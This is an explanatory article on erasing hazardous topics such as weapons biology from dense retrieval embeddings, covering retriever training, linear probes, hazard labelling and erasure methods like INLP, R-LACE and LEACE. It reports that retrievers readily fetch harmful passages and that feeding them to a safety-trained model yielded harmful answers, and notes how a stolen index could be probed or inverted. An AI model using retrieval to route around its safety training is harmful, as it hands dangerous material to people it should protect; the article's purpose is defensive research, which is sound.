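# Can hazardous topics be erased from dense retrieval embeddings without breaking search?

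## What is a dense retriever, and why would anyone erase a topic from it?

A dense retriever is a search system that uses a model, called an encoder, to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It answers a query by returning the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Unlike keyword search, it can match a question to an answer that shares none of its words, which is why many chatbots use one to look up documents before they reply.

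An embedding summarises what a text is about, so it can reveal that the text concerns a hazardous topic. A hazardous topic is a subject, such as weapons-related biology, on which detailed documents could help someone cause serious harm. In practice, labelled examples define the topic's boundaries. Concept erasure changes embeddings so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen label from them, while changing as little else as possible. Researchers have mostly tried it on labels like gender, language or a document's source. Whether it helps with a hazardous topic depends on the goal, and people have at least three different goals for it.

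### How the search works

The encoder is a neural network, now often a language model adapted for the purpose. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one from Alibaba. The network reads the text followed by an end marker, and its internal state at that marker is the embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in the largest version. Queries, but not documents, start with a short instruction that describes the search task.

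Most systems then divide each vector by its own length, so that every embedding has length 1. This is normalisation, and it means that only the direction of a vector matters. To score a document against a query, the system takes the dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

If each vector had two numbers instead of thousands, a query at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a document at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a document at (1, 0), so the first document would rank higher. For vectors of length 1, the dot product s equals the cosine of the angle between them, and the squared distance between them is 2 − 2s. Ranking by highest score therefore gives the same order as ranking by shortest distance, as OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* points out.

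The operator embeds the documents once, in advance, and stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the system encodes only the query. If the index is small, the system can compare the query's vector with every stored vector. A large index groups or links neighbouring vectors so that each search checks only a fraction of them, but the search sometimes misses a true nearest neighbour.

Training is what makes closeness mean relevance. The standard recipe, which *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) gives in a sentence, pulls similar texts together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. Zhang and colleagues start from a query q, a document d⁺ that answers it and a number of documents d⁻ that do not. Leaving out some extra comparison terms, the training process minimises

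−log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how heavily close competitors count. The loss is small when the right document scores well above all the wrong ones. Some of the wrong documents are deliberately tempting, and others are simply the answers to other queries in the same batch. If one of those other texts scores more than 0.1 above the supposed right answer, the formula ignores it, since it may well be a good match that nobody labelled. The first training stage used about 150 million synthetic pairs, which a language model wrote, and the second drew on roughly 12 million of the better ones.

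That formula has no term for topic or harm, but an encoder that encodes subject matter in its vectors gets a lower loss, because a question about viruses is usually answered by a document about viruses and hardly ever by one about tax law. Search therefore depends heavily on topic information, which is the basic reason to worry that erasing a topic will damage search. The vectors also encode incidental attributes. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, embedded summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French and found that the direction of greatest variation in the vectors separated the two languages almost exactly.

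### The encoders in use

An erasure method acts on the vectors of a particular encoder, so it matters which encoders people use. OpenRouter's *Text Embedding Models* page ranks models by how much text customers send through the company's marketplace. In late November 2026, the top three were Qwen3 Embedding 8B (4,096 numbers per embedding), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (1,536) and bge-m3 (1,024), from the Chinese institute BAAI. The top ten also included Qwen3 Embedding 4B (2,560), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (3,072) and Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* page). The two OpenAI models date from January 2024, and OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* still lists them as its newest.

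That ranking leaves out everyone who runs an encoder on their own machines. In July, NVIDIA (2026) released the weights of an 8-billion-parameter encoder that also produces 4,096 numbers. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that the encoder's model family led the retrieval benchmark RTEB as of November 30. Google's *EmbeddingGemma model overview* describes a smaller encoder for phones and laptops that produces 768 numbers, or as few as 128 if storage is limited.

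Older, smaller encoders are also still in use. The assistant in *chATLAS* (2026), which searches the internal documentation of the ATLAS particle-physics experiment, uses a fine-tuned version of the compact model all-mpnet-base-v2. In the paper's tests, larger general-purpose encoders did not consistently outperform it on ATLAS documents. Fan and colleagues tested erasure on ten models, including the same base model, so results on small encoders are still relevant to systems in use. Those results still need checking on models that produce 4,096-number embeddings.

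### Scoring a retriever

Suppose a collection holds exactly two documents relevant to a query, and the retriever ranks them third and seventh.

Hit@k is the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top k results. For this query, Hit@1 is 0 and Hit@5 is 1. Recall@k is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the top k. One of this query's two relevant documents is in the top five, so Recall@5 is 0.5, and both are in the top ten, so Recall@10 is 1. The two measures are equal when each query has only one relevant document, and authors use the names loosely.

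The third measure, nDCG@10, also depends on how high the relevant documents rank. A relevant document at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so the two documents at ranks three and seven score 1/2 and 1/3, for a total of 0.83. A perfect ranking would put them first and second, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. Dividing the first total by the second gives an nDCG@10 of 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1. Evaluators average each measure over many queries.

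For ordinary search, higher is better. For queries that seek hazardous material the same numbers become a measure of risk.

### Reasons for wanting erasure

The plainest reason to erase a topic is that retrievers find passages for malicious queries about as readily as for any others. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (March 2025) tested six retrievers on the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. They had a language model without safety training write a passage answering each request and used a second model to check that the passages were harmful. They then mixed these passages into a collection of Wikipedia passages and counted how often each retriever found the one written for the request. The last column gives the same retrievers' scores on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual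 queries. All figures are percentages of queries.

| Retriever | Right harmful passage ranked first | Right harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage ranked first | Natural Questions, right passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.92 | 99.04 | 50.91 |
| NV-Embed | 59.04 | 78.46 | 97.50 | 59.61 |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69 | 78.46 | 93.85 | 62.66 |
| Contriever | 50.19 | 71.92 | 90.77 | 40.58 |
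| Promptriever | 49.23 | 78.08 | 99.42 | 50.22 |
| DPR | 15.96 | 34.42 | 43.08 | 44.52 |

Four of the six retrievers ranked the right harmful passage first for more than half of the requests. LLM2Vec and Promptriever were built from language models with safety training, but that training did little to stop them from retrieving harmful passages. This is probably because safety training teaches a model to write refusals, and an encoder only returns a vector, which it does for any text. Some document is always nearest to the request, so the search always has a result to return.

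BehnamGhader and colleagues also report that retrievers' performance on malicious queries correlates strongly with their performance on benign ones. The first-rank figures fit this only loosely, since Contriever has the lowest Natural Questions score of the six but still slightly outperforms Promptriever on the harmful requests. However, the four retrievers built from large language models do lead in the top-five column. In another test, with ten similar passages for each of 50 requests, Promptriever ranked the intended passage near second on average when given a more detailed query.

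It is less clear how much of this carries over to a specific hazardous topic such as weapons biology. The requests cover many kinds of harm, with no special focus on that one. A language model wrote each harmful passage to fit one request, and the study warns that retrievers may favour machine-written text. The passages were also mixed into an encyclopaedia, where they stood out. Finding the right passage is harder in a real collection of virology papers, which would contain thousands of legitimate documents that resemble the dangerous ones. The study is good evidence that these retrievers do not filter out harmful passages on their own, but weaker evidence about how often a real searcher would succeed.

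A second reason is that language models trained without dangerous knowledge can still use it when it is supplied to them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. The resulting models did poorly on questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, even after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on these questions, each of which came with the relevant abstract.

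In BehnamGhader and colleagues' study, NV-Embed fetched up to ten passages per request and automatically passed them to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. When the model received ten passages, an automated classifier judged 67.12 percent of its responses harmful. If the retriever supplies information that the language model's developers took care to leave out, the retriever looks like the next place to put a safeguard.

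O'Brien and colleagues raise the main objection themselves in a footnote. If a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could use the tool directly, so the language model adds little. For the same reason, erasing a topic from one retriever does not help if an ordinary web search can find the same documents. Erasure makes most sense for collections that are hard to reach any other way, such as a company's internal reports or a restricted scientific archive.

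Some people want erasure for reasons unrelated to safety. Fan and colleagues give the example of a political scientist who pools senators' tweets with summaries of bills. The embeddings group these texts by source, but the researcher cares about subject. Erasing the source label made matching documents easier to find across sources, so erasing a hazard label may not make documents harder to find.

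### Three goals, three tests

Suppose an institute publishes the embeddings of its library, or loses a copy of its index in a breach. (Publication is realistic, because OpenAI tells customers that they may share their embeddings online.) The institute chose the encoder and built the index, and it can edit the vectors before they are published or stolen. After that, whoever has them can run any classifier on them for as long as they like. This scenario doesn't involve search queries. The goal is to hide a label, and testers check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on embeddings to see whether they reveal that label. They measure leakage, which is how far above chance the probe still predicts the label after erasure. LEACE, the erasure method that Fan and colleagues use, guarantees zero leakage only against linear classifiers, so testers also have to try nonlinear ones.

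A search company has a different problem, because it controls the encoder and the index. Its users can only write queries and see results, so they can't probe the vectors. The company wants to keep hazardous documents out of those results, and it should measure this directly with Hit@k and Recall@k on hazardous queries. It should also measure nDCG@10 on legitimate queries, including those for benign text near the erased topic, such as vaccine research when the topic is weapons-related virology. Finally, it should track target exposure, which is how often documents on the erased topic appear for people who did not ask for them, because moving vectors can change which documents are close together. Some services encode queries and documents with different models. For example, Cohere's *Embed 5*, released in September 2026, lets customers build an index with one encoder and query it with another.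 An operator who erased a topic there would have to apply the erasure to both query and document embeddings.

The company could hide the topic label without keeping hazardous documents out of search results, or the reverse. If it erased the label perfectly, a hazardous document could still be the nearest match to a query that names the same technique or materials. If it instead deleted the hazardous documents from its index, the results would be clean, but every remaining vector would still reveal its topic to a probe. For hosted services, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dual-use database and opening it only to trusted users, which is simpler than either approach.

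The third goal is to publish the weights of an encoder that represents a hazardous topic poorly, whoever runs it. After release, the developer has no control over how the encoder is run, which documents are indexed or what queries are written. If the erasure is a separate step after the encoder, the user can skip it, so the change has to be in the weights, and it has to survive retraining. A fair test would fine-tune the encoder on the topic, as an attacker could, and then measure Hit@k on a hazardous collection, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with their language models and question sets. Even an encoder that passed would protect only against people who have no alternative, and other encoders, such as Qwen3 Embedding 8B, are free to download.

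## Can a hazardous topic be read from an embedding with a linear probe?

Erasing a topic from embeddings is only worth doing if the topic can be detected in them, which is usually tested by training a linear probe. Linear probes easily detect broad subjects such as sport or business. There appears to be no published test of a linear probe on frozen retrieval embeddings with biosecurity or cybersecurity labels, so the evidence on hazardous topics comes from related experiments. These suggest that a probe could identify a general area such as virology fairly easily, but it is much less certain that it could distinguish dangerous virology from vaccine research.

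### Training and scoring a probe

The tester collects texts with labels, 1 for hazardous and 0 for everything else, and embeds them with an encoder that stays unchanged, or "frozen". The most common linear probe is logistic regression. It learns one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a constant b, and gives an embedding x this probability of being hazardous:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

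Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average loss, which is −log p(x) for a hazardous text and −log(1 − p(x)) for any other. Most testers also add a penalty on large weights. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 parameters and can do little computation, so if it succeeds, the embedding already contained the label in a simple form.

The probe has to be scored on texts that were not used to train it. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when the topic is rare. If 2.7 percent of the labels are positive, a probe that labels every text negative is 97.3 percent accurate. AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other studies report F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged texts that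 are positive) and recall (R, the share of positive texts that the probe flags) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the average F1 across the labels.

### Controls

A high score doesn't show what the probe has learned. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, so a perfect score on 600 training texts is no evidence that it has learned the topic. One check is to shuffle the labels and retrain. The held-out AUROC should fall to about 0.5, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the score varies by chance. A stricter check gives each journal or website one random label for all its texts. If the probe still does well on new texts from the same places, it is recognising the source.

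A bag-of-words baseline is the same kind of classifier trained on word counts alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares this baseline with probes that detect unsafe prompts from the internal states of four language models. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the word-based classifier scored 0.640. For one of the four models, the probe's confidence interval on OR-Bench overlapped with the word-based classifier's, and most of that probe's apparent advantage came from testing it on the same set it was trained on.

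If a classifier trained on word counts predicts the hazard label as well as the probe does, the probe may be detecting vocabulary rather than danger. Even so, someone who has only the embeddings can still learn the label.

The last control is to split the data by source. Fan and colleagues found that embeddings group texts by source, so a probe trained on hazardous papers from one database and harmless text from another could score well by recognising the database. Both classes should come from the same sources, and the final test should use sources that were entirely left out of training.

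### Why topic should be easy to read

Encoder training pulls matching texts together, and matching texts usually share a subject. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, turned this intuition into a proof for a simplified case. In their simplest setting, each document has one topic, and its two halves are independent once the topic is known. A model learns to tell true pairs of halves from mismatched ones. The best possible model of this kind yields a ratio, which measures how much more often two halves x and x′ occur together than they would by chance:

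g(x, x′) = P(x, x′) / (P(x) P(x′)) = Σₖ P(topic k | x) · P(x′ | topic k) / P(x′)

The embedding of x is the list of its ratios with a fixed set of "landmark" documents. Each ratio is a weighted sum of the topic probabilities of x, with weights that depend only on the landmark. With enough varied landmarks, a linear map can recover the probabilities exactly.

Suppose the only topics are virology and tax law, equally common. A virology landmark is 1.5 times as likely under virology as it is overall and 0.5 times as likely under tax law, and a tax landmark is the reverse. A text with a 90 percent probability of being about virology then has a ratio of 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.4 for the virology landmark and 0.5 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.6 for the tax landmark. Half the difference between these ratios, plus 0.5, equals the original probability of 0.9. Tosh and colleagues extend the result to documents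 that mix topics, provided that each topic has at least one word that no other topic uses.

Real encoders only roughly fit this picture, because their best possible score corresponds to the logarithm of such a ratio and they have to compress everything into a vector of fixed length. The bigger limitation for hazardous topics is that a "topic" in the proof is whatever determines which texts belong together. Virology surely qualifies, but the line between dangerous and legitimate virology may not, since the same question can match papers on both sides.

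### Measured results

The clearest recent measurement on a retrieval encoder is in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), in which Hua, Chen and colleagues designed a system that lets a user search a company's documents without showing the company the query. To test what an attacker could learn from an embedding, they trained classifiers on 768-dimensional embeddings from E5-base-v2. The classifiers predicted the topic of a news item (four options), whether a film review was positive, and which of 50 people wrote a newsgroup post. The researchers used 60 percent of the texts for training, 20 percent to choose the best classifier and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over five splits.

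Hua and colleagues repeated the attack on what their system sends, a 256-bit code with random noise added. A smaller privacy parameter ε means more noise. The scores are macro F1.

| What the attacker sees | News topic | Sentiment | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.388 |
| 256-bit code, no noise | 0.877 | 0.738 | 0.224 |
| Code with noise, ε = 64 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.174 |
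| Code with noise, ε = 32 | 0.793 | 0.666 | 0.113 |
| Code with noise, ε = 8 | 0.496 | 0.581 | 0.024 |
| Guessing (approximate) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Compressing an embedding from 768 numbers to 256 bits barely lowers the score for predicting topic, but it cuts the score for predicting authorship by over 40 percent. Even the heaviest noise leaves topic prediction well above chance. Hua and colleagues explain that queries on different topics have to retrieve different documents, so their codes have to remain distinguishable. At ε = 32, the system kept 96.9 percent of its normal nDCG@10, averaged over two encoders and three collections, but only by fetching 3,000 candidates and re-ranking them with an encrypted copy of the clean query.

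These figures are limited evidence about whether a linear probe can read a hazardous topic. The attacker used whichever of logistic regression, a small neural network and a set of decision trees did best, so a purely linear attacker might score lower. The encoder saw only the first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, which probably made the task harder. The four news topics are also far coarser than any hazard label.

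Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, probed for something closer to harm. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to embed 47,062 chatbot responses and trained a separate logistic regression for each of eight behaviours that could harm users psychologically, such as claiming to be conscious or encouraging a user to replace human company. They kept responses to related prompts together when dividing the data into training and held-out sets. On held-out responses with human labels, the linear probes had a macro F1 of 0.744. A small neural network scored 0.708, although it ranked responses about as well as the probes did. A language model that read each response in full scored slightly higher than the probes, at 0.771. So a linear probe can detect fairly subtle properties of a text from a frozen embedding, though not all equally well. On claims to have emotions,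 no method had an F1 above 0.576.

The nearest example for a narrow scientific subject is *A pipeline for the retrieval and extraction of domain-specific information*, which used SPECTER, a 2020 encoder for scientific papers. It looked for papers that report immune signatures of COVID-19, which are sets of biological markers associated with different outcomes of infection. Experts checked the output of a simple classifier over several rounds to enlarge a small training set, and in the end 86 percent of the papers it selected were correct. This is encouraging for finding a specialised topic among similar papers, but the topic was defined by what a paper contains, not by how dangerous it is.

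Most other recent harm classifiers use the internal states of chat models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 percent on three benchmarks for harmful content, using Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that safety information is linearly separable in the model's internal states, but its classifiers have 12.6 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as a linear probe on 4,096 numbers would need. The scores therefore show that the information is present, but not that it is linearly separable, and they depend heavily on the benchmark.

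In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called BioSafe-Guard on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 requests to design harmless proteins. It separated 631 new toxin requests from 300 new harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.998. BioSafe-Guard is not a probe, because training changed the whole underlying model, BioLinkBERT, which had already learned from biomedical papers. The result shows that the two kinds of request can be told apart from their text, but not whether a general-purpose encoder preserves the difference. When Quan and colleagues reworded 50 of the toxin requests to remove the telltale terms, detection fell to 80 percent, so even this classifier relied partly on vocabulary.

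*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that linear probes recovered hazard-related information from the frozen genome model Evo 2. The probes predicted the effects of viral mutations, even though Evo 2's developers had removed viruses that infect humans from its training data. The predictions were weak, with a correlation of about 0.2.

### Deciding what counts as hazardous

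A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If the hazardous set consists of papers on enhancing viruses and the harmless set consists of news stories, a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting biology, long technical words or journal style. An AUROC of 0.99 on that test would be almost no evidence that the probe detects hazard. A harder test uses harmless text on nearby topics, such as papers on vaccines or viral surveillance from the same journals. The choice of harmless examples also affects erasure, because an erasure method uses the same labels as the probe and will erase biology in general if that is what the labels distinguish.

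OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29 to 42 percent of these prompts as unsafe.

A probe's harmless training examples need to include both text close to the hazardous topic and ordinary biology. Quan and colleagues trained a general-purpose BERT model on the same 600 requests used to train BioSafe-Guard, and it wrongly blocked only 0.7 percent of harmless protein-design requests. But when they used it to filter requests to Gemini-3-Flash, the chatbot's score on a biology exam fell from 94.0 to 55.5 percent, because the filter blocked ordinary exam questions, which were absent from its training data.

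The best-known candidate for ready-made labels is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats, along with collections of text for training models to forget such material. The biology "forget" corpus consists of papers that the question writers drew on, and the "retain" corpus of general biology papers. Both cybersecurity corpora come from GitHub searches, each with different keywords.

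A tester could label the forget texts 1 and the retain texts 0, which is a much better contrast than papers against news but still too easy. Li and colleagues built the biology retain corpus without papers that contained keywords from the hazardous topics. That suits their purpose, but it removes many of the vaccine and surveillance papers needed for a hard test, so a bag-of-words classifier should do very well. A tester would have to add such near-topic papers by hand. The labels are also a deliberate proxy, because the benchmark covers knowledge between textbook biology and weapons instructions to avoid publishing anything truly dangerous. A probe trained on these corpora would detect that intermediate knowledge.

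Labelling by hand is difficult even for specialists. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) looked for research that makes a microbe or toxin more harmful, as defined by seven criteria in US policy. They started with 20,099 papers that use the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, most of which concern human genetics and mention no microbe. After computer screening and manual review, 145 looked dangerous, but on closer reading only 15 were. Searching for the phrase also misses most of the real cases, since it appeared in only 12 of 62 papers in which researchers gave a microbe a pathogenic ability from another species.

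The team then asked three experts, each with at least 15 years' experience, to judge 22 virus papers. They agreed on 15 and split on seven. The papers were probably harder than average, since the team chose them to illustrate the difficulty. But where experts disagree, there is no agreed answer to check a probe against, and a score near 100 percent on such papers would suggest that the probe had learned something simpler than whether a paper is dangerous.

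### When the hazardous documents are rare

Suppose a probe detects 95 percent of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a library of 100,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous, it flags 95 hazardous documents and 999 non-hazardous ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, is 95 / (95 + 999), or about 9 percent.

AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. To reach 90 percent precision at the same detection rate, the probe could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 9,500. None of the tests above was large enough to establish such a rate. BioSafe-Guard, for example, wrongly flagged three of 300. Real hazards may also be rarer than one in a thousand. At the rate Godbold and colleagues found, 15 in 20,099, the same probe's precision would be below 7 percent.

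The errors also won't be spread evenly. If the library contains 1,000 legitimate virology papers, the 999 false flags could fall on nearly all of them, and the average false-alarm rate would still be only 1 percent.

A probe can be far too imprecise for filtering and still show that the topic can be read from the embeddings. A precision of 9 percent is much too low for a librarian who plans to delete every flagged document. But the same probe is very useful to someone who has stolen the index and wants its most dangerous contents, because it cuts 100,000 candidates to 1,094 and keeps 95 of the 100 targets.

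A search operator can improve accuracy by giving the documents that the probes flag a slower, more careful check. When Akpinar and colleagues used a language model for this check, precision rose from 0.763 for the probes alone to 0.860, and recall rose slightly. Someone who steals the embeddings has only the vectors, but can often reconstruct the gist of the documents from them. In an attack on 100 passages, Hua and colleagues reconstructed text close in meaning to the original from 92 percent of E5's ordinary embeddings.

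## How does linear erasure work, and what does it guarantee?

Linear erasure edits embeddings so that no linear probe can predict the label from them better than a constant guess. Researchers published four main methods between 2020 and 2023, and the latest, LEACE, is proven to do this with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings. The side effects vary with the label, but the proof applies whatever the label means, so it covers weapons biology as well as gender and parts of speech, which are the labels used in most of the tests below.

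A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and half of the texts are hazardous. The hazardous texts average (1, 0) and the harmless ones average (−1, 0), so the overall mean is (0, 0). Across all the texts, x₁ has a variance of 3, x₂ has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1, which gives the covariance matrix

Σ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]

On average, x₂ is the same in both classes, but it tends to rise and fall with x₁.

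### Removing the difference of means

The simplest method finds the mean embedding of each class, μ₁ for hazardous texts and μ₀ for harmless ones, and takes the difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀. It then removes from every embedding the component that lies along δ. If u is δ scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

x′ = x − (x·u)u

In the example, δ is (2, 0), so the method deletes x₁ and leaves (0, x₂). Both class means are then at the origin. Each text moves by x₁, so the average squared change is 3.

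Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) named this method mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They tested it on GloVe, an older set of single-word embeddings, using 7,500 words with male associations and 7,500 with female ones. One projection cut a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent, about the level of guessing. This was an easy test because the words' labels came from their closeness to the direction between "he" and "she", and one projection should easily remove a label defined by a direction. Experts decide what counts as hazardous by reading documents, so that label may not match any single direction as closely.

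A label with n classes needs n − 1 projections. The method's main weakness is that it changes embeddings more than necessary, because it does not account for correlations between the numbers in an embedding.

### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equalising the class means is exactly what linear guardedness requires. For a two-way label, these three statements are equivalent:

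1. No linear predictor b + w·x has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, whatever convex loss the tester uses.
2. The two classes have the same mean embedding.
3. Every number in the embedding has zero covariance with the label.

A loss is convex if the average loss over several predictions is always at least the loss of the average prediction. The log loss used to train logistic regression is convex.

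Equal means imply guardedness for any linear predictor with a convex loss. By convexity, the predictor's average loss on hazardous texts is at least the loss it would have if it gave them all their average prediction, which is b + w·μ₁ because the predictor is linear. The same holds for harmless texts, whose average prediction is b + w·μ₀. If the means μ₁ and μ₀ are equal, the two average predictions are also equal, and always predicting that one value does at least as well as the original predictor.

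In the other direction, if the class means differ, some linear predictor has a lower log loss than the best constant prediction. That constant gives every text a probability p of being hazardous, where p is the share of hazardous texts, and it corresponds to setting all the weights to zero. At that point, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is p(μ − μ₁), where μ is the overall mean and μ₁ is the mean for hazardous texts. This slope isn't zero when the class means differ, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

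The third statement follows from a line of algebra. With labels z of 1 and 0, the covariance between the i-th number and the label is

Cov(xᵢ, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ᵢ − μ₀ᵢ)

which is zero exactly when the two means agree in that position.

EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, later proved on its blog that, for the usual losses, any linear predictor that outperforms a constant predictor must have weights with a positive dot product with δ. So every useful linear probe relies on the difference of means to some extent, even if its weights point mostly in another direction.

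The theorem covers only convex losses, so it doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier's accuracy will fall to chance. Suppose that along some direction 90 percent of hazardous texts score 1 and the rest score −9, while 90 percent of harmless texts score −1 and the rest score 9. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives every text the same prediction. Yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90 percent of the texts correctly. This explains an apparent disagreement. Haghighatkhah and colleagues count misclassified points and warn that a few outliers can make mean projection fail, whereas Belrose and colleagues show that it always achieves guardedness. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, add that a linear score can also have an AUROC above 0.5 when the class means are equal. Embeddings this lopsided are probably unusual, but a tester should check accuracy and AUROC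 as well as the loss.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The oldest of the four methods is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020, *Null It Out*). It trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the label, then removes the component of every embedding that lies along the classifier's weights, which makes that classifier useless. Another linear classifier can usually still predict the label from what remains, so INLP repeats the process until no new classifier beats guessing. For a two-way label, each round removes one direction.

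In the example, a least-squares probe has weights proportional to (1, −1). It uses x₂, even though x₂ has the same average in both classes, because subtracting x₂ cancels some of the variation in x₁ that is unrelated to the label. Removing the direction (1, −1) replaces both numbers with their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. The class means are now (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a probe can still separate the classes. The second round removes the direction (1, 1), which reduces every embedding to zero.

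Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP needed 14 rounds on GloVe to match a single mean projection. They also checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words, the measurement here that comes closest to search. The full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbours, while mean projection changed eight.

INLP did improve one result. Agreement between the embeddings and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached 0.478 on average by following one mean projection with 34 random ones, so the later rounds of INLP seem to have done little more than remove arbitrary directions.

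*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) explains part of this collateral damage. Suppose some of an embedding's numbers encode the concept and separate the classes perfectly, while the rest encode other things. Standard training maximizes the gap between the classes, which depends on the texts closest to the boundary. If other features happen to separate those few texts too, giving those features weight widens the gap, so the probe uses them too. INLP then removes a direction tilted toward those features, which mixes the concept with them in a way that later rounds can't undo. Each further round can shorten the vectors, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

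In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the useful features when the concept being erased was more strongly correlated with the main task. This is a concern for hazardous topics because danger and subject matter are closely correlated.

### R-LACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the sequence of probes with a contest between two players. One player chooses the weights θ of a linear classifier to make its loss small. The other chooses a projection P, which removes k directions, to make that loss large:

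min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(label, θ·Px)

The aim is a projection that works against every linear classifier at once, so that one well-chosen direction can replace many rounds of INLP.

A mixture of two projections usually isn't a projection, which makes the set of projections awkward to search. R-LACE, the relaxed version of the method, also allows the mixtures, which are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. The algorithm takes a step to improve the classifier, then one to improve the matrix, moves the matrix back to the nearest allowed one, and repeats. In the paper's tests, the result was close to a true projection.

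Ravfogel and colleagues compared R-LACE with INLP on short online biographies embedded with the language model BERT. The concept to erase was the person's gender, and the useful information to keep was their profession. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers in percent.

| Embeddings | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.32 | 79.14 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction removed | 52.48 | 78.86 |
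| INLP, 1 direction removed | 98.98 | 79.09 |
| INLP, 100 directions removed | 53.21 | 71.94 |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.52 | 30.0 |

R-LACE hid gender by removing a single direction and barely reduced profession accuracy, while INLP had to remove about 100 directions and reduced it by seven percentage points. However, profession is only weakly related to gender, so these results are weak evidence about whether erasure can remove a hazardous topic without damaging search for closely related legitimate research.

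R-LACE requires the user to choose k, and its search is slow and isn't guaranteed to reach perfect erasure. The theorem also shows that the search is unnecessary for a two-way label. An orthogonal projection that removes one direction equalises the class means only if that direction is δ, so the ideal R-LACE solution is mean projection. In the example, both leave (0, x₂).

### LEACE

Mean projection, INLP and R-LACE all use orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point of some fixed line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Belrose and colleagues dropped that restriction and looked for the map r(x) = Px + b that gives the embeddings zero covariance with the label while minimising the average squared distance between r(x) and x.

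Applying P to the embeddings also multiplies their covariance with the label by P, so the map meets the covariance condition exactly when P sends that covariance to zero. For a two-way label, this means Pδ = 0.

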